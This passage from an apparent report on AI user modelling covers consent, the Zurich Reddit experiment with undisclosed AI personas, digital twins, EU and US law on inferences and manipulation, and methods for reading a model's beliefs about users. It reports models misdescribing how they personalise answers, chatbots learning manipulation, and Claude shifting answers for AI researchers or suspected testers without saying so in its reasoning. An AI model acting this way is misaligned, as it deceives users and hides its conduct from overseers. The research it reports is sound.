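Even this procedure covered only the people in the study. One interview question invited participants to talk about arrests, including those of friends and family, who hadn't consented.

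The same problem arises every day with assistants. The woman told her assistant about her brother's divorce to plan a birthday party. Requiring his consent before she could mention it would go too far, since people have always discussed their relatives with friends, doctors and lawyers. But he told her about the divorce because she is his sister, and she can't give permission on his behalf for every later use of that information.

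When a user tells an assistant about someone else, a reasonable limit is to let the assistant use what she says about him only to help her. It shouldn't build a separate profile of him, combine her account of him with a colleague's, or use her account to choose which advertisements he sees. If he uses the same assistant, it shouldn't tell him what she said or act on it in his conversations. Within this limit, the assistant could still help her plan seating that keeps him away from his former wife.

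Refusing consent doesn't protect people from inferences based on other people's data. If enough vegetarians of a certain age and city share their shopping records, a company can guess what a similar person buys even if she shared none of her own. Her refusal can't prevent this, so protection has to come from limits on what companies may do with such guesses.

### Public posts and the experiment on Reddit

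People who post in public expect strangers to read their posts, but that doesn't mean they expect someone to build a profile from those posts and use it on them. Researchers often treat public posts as free to study. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 finding that only 13.9% of the Reddit studies examined mentioned an ethics board or something similar. It also describes researchers who had ethical approval but retracted their paper after the community they had studied complained. Asking every poster for consent would make much useful research impossible, including research on online abuse. The case for consent is stronger when researchers single out individuals, and stronger still when they try to change them.

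Researchers linked to the University of Zurich did both between November 2024 and March 2025. They worked on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who changes their mind awards the persuasive comment a "delta". According to the researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), they randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI reply:

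- A generic reply used only the post.
- A personalised reply also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. A language model had inferred these from the person's last 100 posts and comments.
- A "community aligned" reply came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, and another model picked the one that the researchers then posted from an account that didn't disclose the use of AI. *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), written by the forum's moderators, lists accounts that falsely claimed to belong to a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) later analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed some personal or professional identity.

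The researchers defended the experiment by saying that people on the forum ask for opposing arguments, that a researcher had read every comment to check for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's ban on undisclosed AI. They also argued that telling people would have ruined the study. In a comment quoted in The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025), they wrote that "an unaware setting was necessary" because real manipulators don't announce themselves.

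Researchers can withhold part of the truth from people who have agreed to take part in a study. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants gave informed consent to the experiments without learning whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The appeal to realism still has some force, because people who know they are in a study may be more guarded. But asking for arguments on r/ChangeMyView does not mean agreeing to be profiled or to hear from an invented rape survivor. The researchers could at least have asked the subreddit's moderators, who say they would have refused.

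The results make the profiling look even harder to justify. Personalised replies earned deltas 18% of the time (95% confidence interval 13% to 25%) and generic ones 17% (12% to 23%), so inferring people's ethnicity and politics had no detectable benefit. Both rates were far above the 3% for human comments. But this comparison can't separate the quality of the AI's arguments from the effect of its false identities, which weakens the claim that the knowledge gained justified the deception.

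Covert persuasion may change people's opinions less than the outcry suggested. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 participants. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after one openly persuasive conversation. The Zurich accounts, however, argued openly and hid only who was arguing. The complaint was also about deception and profiling, so a small effect on opinions wouldn't answer it.

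Even if each poster had consented, the experiment would still have affected other members, who read the comments and replied to them. They may now wonder which of their fellow members are real, a worry that Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, raised in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). A forum's moderators can't consent for every member, but they can say whether an experiment would damage the forum.

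The university's ethics committee had seen an earlier plan in April 2024. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended informing participants as much as possible and following Reddit's rules. These recommendations were not binding. The moderators say the researchers then switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

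After the moderators complained, the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but called the risks minimal and declined to oppose publication. The moderators told the forum about the experiment in April 2025. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers apologised and agreed not to publish. The university said the researchers were responsible because the lead researcher had left before the experiment began. Its committee promised to make its reviews stricter and to consult online communities before future experiments.

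### The dead

A dead person cannot agree to be simulated or withdraw from a simulation, but companies and families may still want one. *Beyond Deepfakes*, an international statement on the ethics of simulating real people, lists grief support and the continuation of creative projects among the proposed uses.

People care about what happens to their reputation and secrets after they die, and societies honour wills partly for that reason. Some hold that modelling a dead person harms nobody, but even if the dead have no interests, the living do. A man who knows that his messages will be used to train a chatbot after his death may stop writing honestly to his friends.

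The best evidence of a dead person's consent is what they said about this kind of use while alive. Permission to publish someone's letters doesn't cover a system that writes new ones in their voice. Relatives can report what the person would have wanted, but they have wishes of their own and may disagree with each other. Each relative can also decide whether to talk to the simulation. Because the dead person can't withdraw consent, an advance agreement should name someone who can switch the simulation off, and perhaps set a date when it ends. Friends whose messages are in the archive are often still alive, so they have the same claims as the woman's brother.

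### Speaking for patients

Doctors face a related problem with patients who are alive but can't decide, for example because they are unconscious. Relatives usually have to work out what the patient would have chosen. In a 2006 review, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler found that such surrogates predicted patients' choices correctly 68% of the time.

An earlier proposal, the patient preference predictor, would estimate a patient's wishes from the known preferences of demographically similar people. Critics objected that this uses the wrong kind of evidence, even if the predictions are accurate. A patient refuses a ventilator for his own reasons, not because most men of his age would refuse one. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, a language model trained on material from the patient's own life, such as earlier treatment decisions. They argue that its predictions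 would reflect the patient's values more directly and could relieve relatives of some of the burden of deciding.

Other objections apply to the personalised version too:

- The patient may never have agreed to this use of their writing. Supporters can reply that hospitals could ask people in advance, as they do with written instructions about treatment. That works only for those who were asked in time.
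- What someone wrote about politics or work may say little about life support. Digital twins, after all, predict poorly outside the topics of their data. The reply is that the predictor only has to improve on relatives, which researchers can test with patients who are still able to answer.
- People's wishes change when they fall ill. Relatives face this difficulty as well, but they may have spoken to the patient last week.
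- A number on a screen could push relatives aside. Doctors could present it as one piece of evidence, though an exhausted daughter may find it hard to overrule.

The proposal is easiest to defend when the patient chose the software while well, checked its answers to a range of medical questions, and named a person who could override it. Without that consent, a more accurate prediction could still help relatives understand what the patient would have wanted, but it wouldn't give the software the patient's authority to decide.

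### Twins that negotiate or date

A healthy person can supervise a twin, correct it and switch it off, but the twin's actions also affect other people. John Danaher and Sven Nyholm addressed this in a 2024 article on digital duplicates, their term for AI systems that imitate a particular person. They hold that creating and using a duplicate is permissible if the person gives informed consent to its creation and continuing use, it has at least some value, third parties are told what it is, its makers take appropriate steps to limit harm, and the situation doesn't call for the real person's presence. Meeting all five conditions is meant to be enough, but a duplicate that misses one isn't necessarily wrong.

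Tech Policy Press' *Digital twins demand a new social contract* mentions duplicates that negotiate for their owners. Suppose the woman sends one to agree a rent with a landlord, and another to chat with possible partners on a dating app:

| Condition | Negotiating a rent | Dating |
|---|---|---|
| Informed consent | Covers terms and limits she set in advance | Harder, since she can't foresee what it will say about her |
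| Some value | Saves time and perhaps money | Saves time on unsuitable matches |
| Openness | The landlord must know it's a twin | Each match must know before confiding in it |
| Limits on harm | A maximum rent, and no contract without her approval | No intimate details, no promises, and no reuse of what matches reveal |
| Presence not required | Usually met | Doubtful once the aim is to get to know her |

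Letting her twin negotiate the rent can be acceptable if she makes the final decision. She needs to make it herself because the twins in Park and colleagues' study predicted choices about money no better than a simple average did. Her twin's offers might also reveal how much she can afford.

The dating twin can be acceptable as a filter that asks about children or smoking, if everyone knows it's software, but not when it conducts the courtship. A man who receives a long message from a woman takes it to mean that she chose to spend an evening on him, but her twin can send forty such messages at once. Telling him that the twin wrote it removes the deception, but he still doesn't get her attention, which is what he was hoping for.

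The principle requires the owner's consent but only openness towards the other side. That is enough if the landlord or the match can easily insist on a human. If most landlords accepted only twins, or a dating app ranked people who refused them last, those who refused would lose a home or a chance of meeting someone, and their agreement would no longer be voluntary.

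## What does the law require of systems that model individuals?

Suppose a woman tells her AI assistant over several months that she sleeps badly, has cancelled plans and can't face her inbox. She never mentions depression, but the assistant adds "probably depressed" to her profile. It stops suggesting parties, advises her to see a doctor, and starts recommending a €900 online course that promises to lift low moods. The company that runs the assistant earns a commission on each sale.

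In the European Union, two laws matter most. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs what a company may record about a user and how it may use that information. The AI Act of 2024 bans some ways of influencing users. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so a user's rights there depend largely on what the company has promised and which state the user lives in.

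### A guess is personal data

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The information doesn't have to be true or come from that person. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice of the EU held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data, because opinions and assessments can relate to someone just as facts can.

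In a later case, Austria's postal service had used an algorithm to estimate people's political leanings from social and demographic characteristics, and one man was offended by the party affinity it assigned to him. He sought compensation, and in 2023 the Court held that he had to show actual damage, but that the damage didn't have to reach any minimum level of seriousness.

The GDPR's term for this kind of guessing is profiling. According to the legal commentary *Profiling (Article 4(4) GDPR)*, profiling requires automated processing, an evaluation of personal aspects, and an identifiable person. The entry "probably depressed" meets all three conditions. A learned vector attached to the woman's account probably does too, since the definition doesn't depend on format. An implicit user model is a harder case because, although the company is processing her messages, there may be no record to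 show her or correct if the guess exists only in the network's activations during a reply.

### When a guess is about health

Profiling is legal if the company has one of six legal bases for it. A company that offers an assistant would normally rely on the user's consent, on necessity for its contract with her, or on a legitimate interest that her own interests don't override. In *Meta Platforms* (2023), the Court held that the contract basis covers only processing that is objectively indispensable to the service. It also held that Meta's interest in personalised advertising did not override its users' interests if they hadn't consented. A company whose assistant remembers a user's diet at her request has a stronger case for the contract basis than Meta had.

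Health data needs a further justification. The GDPR prohibits processing data about health, religion, sexual orientation and some other subjects unless an exception applies. For a commercial assistant, the most relevant exception is explicit consent.

The Court has extended this protection to inferences. Case C-184/20, decided in 2022, concerned a Lithuanian law that put officials' declarations of interests online, including the names of their spouses or partners. A partner's name isn't sensitive in itself, but readers can deduce a person's sexual orientation from it. The Court held that publishing data that can indirectly reveal such facts counts as processing sensitive data. In *Meta Platforms* it added that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was looking for it. In 2024 it held that orders for pharmacy products are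 health data even if the products are only probably for the customer.

The entry "probably depressed" is therefore almost certainly health data, even if the woman is well. It is less clear whether her original messages are health data too. If data counts as sensitive whenever someone could deduce an illness from it, a list of restaurants without stairs would be health data, and an assistant would need explicit consent for much of what it stores. The Court has not said how weak a clue must be before it falls outside the rule.

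It is also unclear whether switching on an assistant's memory amounts to explicit consent. Legal consent must be specific and informed, so a general setting that doesn't mention mental health is a weak legal basis for inferring that a user has depression. This could affect many users. In the ChatGPT memories that Dash and colleagues studied, health was the most common kind of specially protected information, appearing in 61% of the entries that contained any such information.

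### Seeing and correcting an inference

The woman can ask the company for a copy of her personal data, including what it has inferred. She can have inaccurate data corrected, and she can have data deleted if the company had no legal basis for it or if she withdraws the consent it relied on. If the company relies on a legitimate interest, she can object, and it must stop using the data unless it shows compelling grounds to continue. If she objects to direct marketing, the company must always stop using her data for that purpose. Her right to transfer data to another service is narrower. European regulators interpret it as covering what she provided and what the company observed about her, but not what it inferred.

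Correction works best for facts. If the profile entry is "has depression" and the woman doesn't have it, the entry is wrong. If the entry is "72% likely to be depressed", the company can reply that it accurately records what its model calculated. The company could cite *Nowak*, where the Court noted that the right to correction doesn't let a candidate replace wrong exam answers with right ones, because the script has to show what the candidate knew at the time. The woman could answer that the company uses the entry to decide how to treat her, so its accuracy should depend on whether she is depressed. She can at least add a statement of her own to an incomplete record. If the guess had no legal basis, she can avoid the argument about accuracy by asking for deletion.

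Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that these rights protect the data people provide much better than the inferences companies draw from it. They cited a 2014 judgment about Dutch residence permits, in which the Court held that an official's legal analysis of an application was not itself the applicant's personal data. The Court also stated that data protection law is not meant to ensure that decisions are correct. Wachter and Mittelstadt concluded that someone can have full access to their data and still have no way to challenge a bad inference from it.

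They proposed a new right covering high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage a reputation and are hard to verify, and that feed into important decisions. Before using one, a company would have to show that:

- the data is an acceptable basis for the inference;
- the inference is relevant to the purpose and acceptable for it;
- the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

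The person could then challenge the inference. For the depression entry, the company would have to explain why messages about sleep justify a conclusion about mental illness, why that conclusion should affect which courses it recommends, and how often its model is right. Many companies would have trouble defending their assistants' accuracy, given how often the models in MirageBench made unsupported claims about users.

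Under the proposal, a company might have to collect medical records to prove that its guesses about depression are reliable, which would make the intrusion worse. Regulators would also have to decide which inferences are acceptable, and reasonable people disagree about that. The Court's rulings since 2019 have strengthened the protection of sensitive inferences, but they don't require a company to show in advance that an inference is reliable. The GDPR's general principles of fairness and accuracy could support such a duty, though no ruling has clearly established it.

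### Decisions made by software alone

Article 22 of the GDPR, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, lists three exceptions: explicit consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by law. Even then, the company must provide safeguards, which may include a human who can intervene. If the decision uses health data, the GDPR narrows the exceptions to explicit consent and substantial public interest.

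A company isn't exempt from these rules just because it supplies a score and leaves the decision to someone else. In 2023 the Court held that an automated credit score is itself a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. If the assistant's company sold a lender a score that reflected the woman's supposed depression, and the lender relied on it, both companies would have obligations to her.

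A customer refused a contract because of an automated credit assessment can demand an explanation. In Case C-203/22, an Austrian phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's summary of its judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company that made the assessment must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of their data it used, and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough. It may be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. If the company objects that this would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

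Most of what an assistant does, such as suggesting a quiet restaurant, falls outside Article 22 because it doesn't significantly affect anyone, but some recommendations can fall within it. In guidelines adopted in 2018, European regulators stated that targeted advertising usually has no significant effect but may have one if it exploits a known vulnerability. Their example is someone in financial difficulty who regularly sees advertisements for high-interest loans. Repeatedly offering an expensive course to a person with depression is similar, but no Court ruling settles whether Article 22 applies.

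### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques in a way that distorts people's decisions and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025) explain each element of the ban. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the ban means.

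| Element | The Commission's interpretation | What a regulator would have to show about the €900 course |
|---|---|---|
| Placing on the market, putting into service or use | Covers both the developer and a business that uses the system | The company offered the assistant in the EU |
| A prohibited technique | Includes messages that exploit an individual's vulnerabilities, even if no human intended it | The assistant used her low mood to sell the course, or misled her about it |
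| Material distortion of behaviour | The technique substantially reduces the ability to make an informed decision; a minor influence isn't enough | She bought the course, or was likely to, when she otherwise wouldn't have |
| Significant harm | Physical, psychological or financial; severity, duration and the person's vulnerability all count | She went into debt, for instance, or gave up effective treatment |

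There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the decision and from the decision to the harm. The regulator can act before the harm occurs if the harm is reasonably likely.

The Commission considers the ban applicable to chatbots that pick up manipulative techniques in training, even if nobody intended them to, as happened with Williams and colleagues' chatbots. This matters for systems that learn from user feedback. A company has a defence if the manipulation was incidental and it took appropriate steps to prevent significant harm.

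To test for distortion, regulators would normally ask how a technique affects an average member of the targeted group. The Commission accepts that this may not work for highly personalised manipulation, and in those cases it allows regulators to consider the effect on a specific individual. A company therefore can't defend itself just by showing that most people would have ignored the offer.

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if there is also distorted behaviour and significant harm, but the regulator doesn't have to prove a manipulative technique or a reduced ability to make informed decisions. Disability includes long-term mental impairments, so the provision could protect someone with chronic depression but probably not someone having a bad month. The Commission excludes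 loneliness from this provision because anyone can experience it, although exploiting it could still violate the general ban on manipulation.

In one of the Commission's examples, which is close to the depression case, a therapeutic chatbot exploits the limited intellectual capacities of people with mental disabilities to sell them expensive medical products. The guidelines also contrast two systems that detect customers' emotions. Doing this openly to improve support is lawful persuasion, while doing it secretly to offer products at higher prices when the customer is most likely to buy is manipulation. Openness and consent therefore count in a company's favour, but the Commission adds that a technique people know about can still be manipulative if they can't resist it.

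Significant harm would often be the hardest element to prove. An unwanted €900 purchase might qualify for someone in debt but not for someone with savings, and an unwanted €10 subscription almost certainly wouldn't. The Commission also wants regulators to interpret the bans narrowly, because violations carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. EU consumer law is easier to apply because it prohibits unfair commercial practices that are likely to change an average consumer's purchasing decision, without requiring significant harm. It also gives extra protection to groups who are vulnerable because of mental infirmity.

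The Act's rules on emotion recognition probably wouldn't help the woman, because they cover only systems that use biometric data, and ordinary text isn't biometric. They could apply to a system that reads a user's heart rate, like the one Wei and colleagues tested.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to several digital laws in its Digital Omnibus package. The part on the AI Act became law in July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026). The regulation kept the two bans on manipulation and exploitation and added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Companies have had to comply with the new bans since 2 December 2026. The regulation also postponed most obligations for high-risk systems, such as those used for credit scoring, to December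 2027.

Two of its other changes affect user models. Developers may now process sensitive data to detect and correct bias in a wider range of AI systems, if this is strictly necessary. A company could use this rule to check whether its assistant gives worse advice to people with depression, but not to personalise the advice. The regulation also clarifies who supervises assistants. According to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Commission's AI Office is responsible if the same company develops both the assistant and the general-purpose model behind it, as OpenAI and Google do, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and financial institutions.

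The existing GDPR still applies because the proposed changes to it are not law (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, which could have freed some companies from the GDPR when they handle profiles without names. The member states rejected this in their October 2026 position but supported allowing some use of sensitive data to train AI models, with safeguards (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The campaign group noyb objected in *AI* (2026) that the member states' text creates "massive loopholes for AI". The European Parliament had to agree its own position before negotiations with the member states could begin.

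### The United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. If the assistant's company promised never to use health information for marketing, recommending the course because of the depression entry could be deceptive. If the company made no such promise, the FTC would have to argue that the practice is unfair, which is harder.

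In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, to explain how their companion chatbots work, including how they use and share personal information from conversations. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency was seeking documents on privacy policies as well as safety. These orders and subpoenas do not establish that any of the companies broke the law.

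The federal law on medical privacy applies to healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, so it usually doesn't cover what someone tells a general assistant. *When your AI knows you better than anyone*, an opinion piece published by OECD.AI, notes that in much of the world the law treats conversations with AI like any other data in the cloud. It suggests giving them privileges similar to those of health and legal records.

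California gives people the clearest rights over inferences. Its privacy law expressly counts an inference as personal information if a business uses it to build a profile of someone's preferences, psychological trends or behaviour. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that a business must disclose such inferences on request, even if it generated them internally. Californians can also ask for corrections. An amendment that took effect in 2025 clarifies that personal information can exist inside an AI system that can output it.

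From January 2027, California will also require businesses to notify people before using automated technology to replace human judgement in significant decisions about them, and in many cases to let them opt out. These are decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. The rules exclude advertising, so they wouldn't cover the €900 course.

Washington State's health privacy law covers health information that a company infers from other data. The company needs the person's consent to collect this information, unless it needs the information to provide a service the person requested.

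Tennessee's and California's laws on digital replicas concern how someone looks or sounds. Tennessee protects people's voices against unauthorised imitation. California restricts contracts that let a studio use a digital replica in place of a performer, and it also restricts unauthorised replicas of dead celebrities. A digital twin that predicts a person's survey answers in plain text, without using their name, face or voice, would generally fall outside these laws. In the EU, the GDPR would cover the data behind such a twin, but only while the person is alive.

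### What the company owes the woman

| What it does | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Stores "probably depressed" | Clear that it needs a legal basis and an exception for health data; contested whether a general memory setting provides them | No general federal ban; Washington may require consent |
| Receives a request to see the entry | Clear that it must disclose it | Clear in California; no general federal right |
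| Receives a request to correct it | Clear for a false statement of fact; contested for a probability | California has a right to correction, with similar uncertainty about predictions |
| Advises her to see a doctor | Still needs a legal basis for using health data, but is very unlikely to be manipulation | Generally allowed |
| Recommends the €900 course for commission | She can object to direct marketing; contested whether the AI Act bans it | Deceptive if it contradicts the company's promises; otherwise contested |
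| Sells the entry to a lender | Clear that she has a right to an explanation if the lender relies on it for an automated decision | Federal credit-reporting law would probably let her see and dispute it |

The contested entries mostly concern the change in recommendations, which is also what the woman is least likely to notice.

### Enforcement

Regulators have punished companies for profiling, mostly under privacy law. In 2024 Ireland's regulator fined LinkedIn €310 million for analysing users' behaviour and targeting advertisements without a valid legal basis. In 2025 Italy's regulator fined Luka, which makes the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million, partly because it had no adequate legal basis for processing users' data.

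Some cases concerned sensitive inferences. Norway's regulator fined the dating app Grindr 65 million kroner in 2021 for sharing users' data with advertisers. It reasoned that merely being on Grindr reveals something about a person's sexual orientation, and a court in Oslo upheld the fine in 2024. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page on the German news site Netzpolitik, reported in 2026 that a Microsoft subsidiary had to pay a record fine over sensitive Grindr data.

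Two American cases are closer to the depression example. In 2023 the online therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after the FTC accused it of breaking its promises by sharing customers' mental health information with Facebook and other advertising companies. In 2025 the website Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million to settle claims by California's attorney general. Among other things, it had sent advertisers the titles of articles people were reading, some of which suggested the reader had just received a serious diagnosis.

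BetterHelp and Healthline sent data to other companies, which left evidence outside their own systems. An assistant that infers something about a user and uses it only to change its own recommendations leaves no such evidence. To build a case, a regulator would need the stored profile and some way to find out what the assistant would have recommended without it.

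## Can we find out what a model believes about its user?

A regulator who obtained the woman's stored profile would still not have everything her assistant used, because the language model also forms an implicit user model from what she writes during a conversation. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user mentions the Eiffel Tower, then asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. The model gives the rate for the euro, apparently because it has inferred that the user is French, although the user never said so.

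Researchers often call a model's inference about its user a belief. They use the word for an internal state that predicts and shapes the model's answers, without implying that the model is conscious. To find out what a model believes about a user, researchers can ask the model, read the reasoning it writes before it answers, or decode its activations.

### Asking the model

Asking a model what it believes about its user is easy and needs no special access, but the answers are unreliable. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) cites earlier work in which language models did not admit to personalising their answers when asked, and tended to misdescribe how they had reached them. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also points out that conversation alone can't show whether a model is reporting its internal state or making up a report.

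Asking a model what it believes about a user can also create the belief. Suppose the assistant recommends a cheap restaurant and the woman asks whether it thinks she is short of money. The model can reread the conversation, notice that she complained about her rent, and answer yes, even if the rent had no influence on the recommendation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) gives this as one reason to look at activations instead, along with the possibility that a model might not answer honestly.

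Still, asking can produce useful information. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models what the sender of a particular message most likely intended. For Reddit posts whose writers had been in the wrong, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro used the phrase "seeking validation" in more than a quarter of their outputs. The researchers also had three models rate long conversations in which six people had developed severe delusions with a chatbot's encouragement. As the conversations went on, two of the three models gave increasingly high scores to assumptions linked with sycophancy, such as that the user wanted emotional support.

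Cheng and colleagues found that asking a model for its assumptions could make its next reply more sycophantic, so the method can alter the behaviour it is meant to explain. Human annotators rated the accuracy of GPT-4o's descriptions at 4.3 out of 5 on average, but they were judging whether the descriptions fitted the message, not whether the model would have used them.

### Reading its reasoning

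Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and this sometimes mentions the user. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) put demographic cues into requests for code. References to nationality were 21.6 percentage points more common in the models' reasoning than in their final responses, so someone who saw only the responses would have missed many of them.

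But a belief can affect an answer without appearing in the reasoning. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) studied this using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which gives the model the email address of the user's account. They varied the address, the name and a short memory file across 280 identities, including well-known AI researchers, other celebrities and invented members of the public. The tasks had nothing to do with who was asking. In one, Claude chose what to do in an ethical dilemma and then said how confident it was that it would really act that way.

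Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident when the user appeared to be a well-known figure in AI than when the user was an ordinary member of the public. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the drop was 5.0 points. Claude also gave slightly lower grades to AI-written answers when a well-known AI figure asked for the grade. These shifts are small, but they have no obvious benefit.

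A second model read summaries of Claude's reasoning and found a mention of the user's identity in only 118 of 14,066 trials (0.84%). The full reasoning wasn't available and may have contained more mentions. However, the drop in confidence for Askell was about the same when the researchers switched reasoning off, which suggests that the written reasoning didn't cause it.

Zhong and colleagues then compared 24 models from six families. Askell's name lowered confidence for 22 of them, and the drop was statistically significant for 16. GLM-4.6, an older Chinese model, mentioned the user in 64% of its reasoning texts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%, but the latest Claude and GPT models did so in less than 3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63%.

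When the memory file stated that an unknown user tested Claude for misaligned behaviour, Claude's reasoning mentioned the user much more often, in as many as 25% of responses for some identities. Reasoning may therefore reveal a model's use of stated facts about someone's job better than its use of associations with a name.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) found a similar difference between models when it searched for influences on their decisions that their reasoning didn't mention. It flagged 30 such influences across six models. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned ten of them in its reasoning, and another 17 had no significant effect on its decisions. A mention of the user in a model's reasoning is therefore a useful lead for an auditor, but the lack of one isn't evidence that the user's identity made no difference.

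### A probe with three numbers

The activations at one point in a network form a long list of numbers. A linear probe is a simple formula that estimates an attribute from this list by multiplying each number by a weight and adding the results. If $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ the list of weights and $b$ a constant, the estimated probability is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

Suppose there are only three activations, $h=(2,\,-1,\,0.5)$, and a probe for low income has the weights $w=(0.8,\,-0.4,\,0.2)$ and $b=-1$. The score in the exponent is $1.6+0.4+0.1-1=1.1$, which gives an estimated probability of 75% that the model is treating the user as having a low income. Researchers find the weights by fitting the formula to many labeled conversations, then test the probe on conversations not used in the fitting.

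They can also use the probe's weights to change the model's behaviour, which is called steering. Subtracting $2w$ from the activations gives $(0.4,\,-0.2,\,0.1)$, and the probe's estimate falls to 36%. The model then continues its calculation from the altered activations. If its answers change accordingly, the activations that the probe reads have some influence on what the model writes.

Chen and colleagues used this approach in 2024 to find the four user attributes in Meta's chatbot and to remove the direct flights to Hawaii from its answer. In a talk about the work, Viégas (2024) said the probe for lower socioeconomic status was 97% accurate. She also cautioned that when a user writes "I own a Rolls-Royce" and the probe predicts that the user is wealthy, it could be responding to the words "Rolls-Royce" rather than to anything about the user.

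Steering doesn't fully resolve whether a representation is about the user's wealth or about expensive things in general, because amplifying either would change the model's travel advice. A better test would use sentences that mention expensive things but imply that the user is short of money, such as "My boss owns a Rolls-Royce and I can't pay my rent."

Later work has tied internal signals more closely to particular answers. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) used five models to compare conversations that contained a demographic cue with matched ones that didn't. The strength of an internal signal correlated with how much the recommendations changed, with correlations of up to 0.87. When a conversation contained several cues, their signals were mostly additive but their effects on the recommendations were not, so someone who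 could read each signal correctly would still have trouble predicting the answer.

Probes can find associations that behavioural tests miss. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) added a line such as "For reference, I'm a" followed by a demographic group to questions about various professions, then measured the model's internal representation of the user's expertise. It concluded that behavioural tests underestimate the demographic associations in these models. An association may do no harm if it never affects an answer, but a test with a few dozen questions can't rule out an effect on other answers.

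### Decoders that answer in words

A probe can detect only what its designers trained it to detect. In *LatentQA* (2024), Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced a more flexible method, in which a second language model receives the activations of the model being studied and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Choi and colleagues at Transluce, a research organisation, adapted this method to user models and tested it on two Llama models from Meta, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

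To train and test the decoder, the researchers needed to know what the models believed. They inferred this from the models' behaviour and called it a revealed belief. For example, if someone asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, its revealed belief is that the user lives in Japan. The method requires care because the question itself can determine the answer. When the researchers asked Llama for a story about the user, the main character was almost always female.

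On real conversations, the decoder for the smaller model identified the user's gender correctly 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the model directly. The decoder predicted the gender implied by the model's behaviour 73% of the time. The 73% figure is more relevant because the purpose is to find out what the model believes, even when it is wrong.

The gap was wider for the larger model. The decoder was right about gender in 47% of cases, compared with 26% for an open question and 6% for multiple choice. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking may become less reliable as models become more capable. But the researchers hadn't found a way to establish this model's revealed beliefs from the real conversations, so they compared its answers with the users' actual gender. This means a wrong answer could be an accurate report of a mistaken belief. The decoder's 47% is also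 a poor result, because always answering "male" would have done as well if about half the users were men.

Asking the smaller model worked well for most other attributes, especially with multiple-choice questions. Gender may be unusual because developers train models not to guess it.

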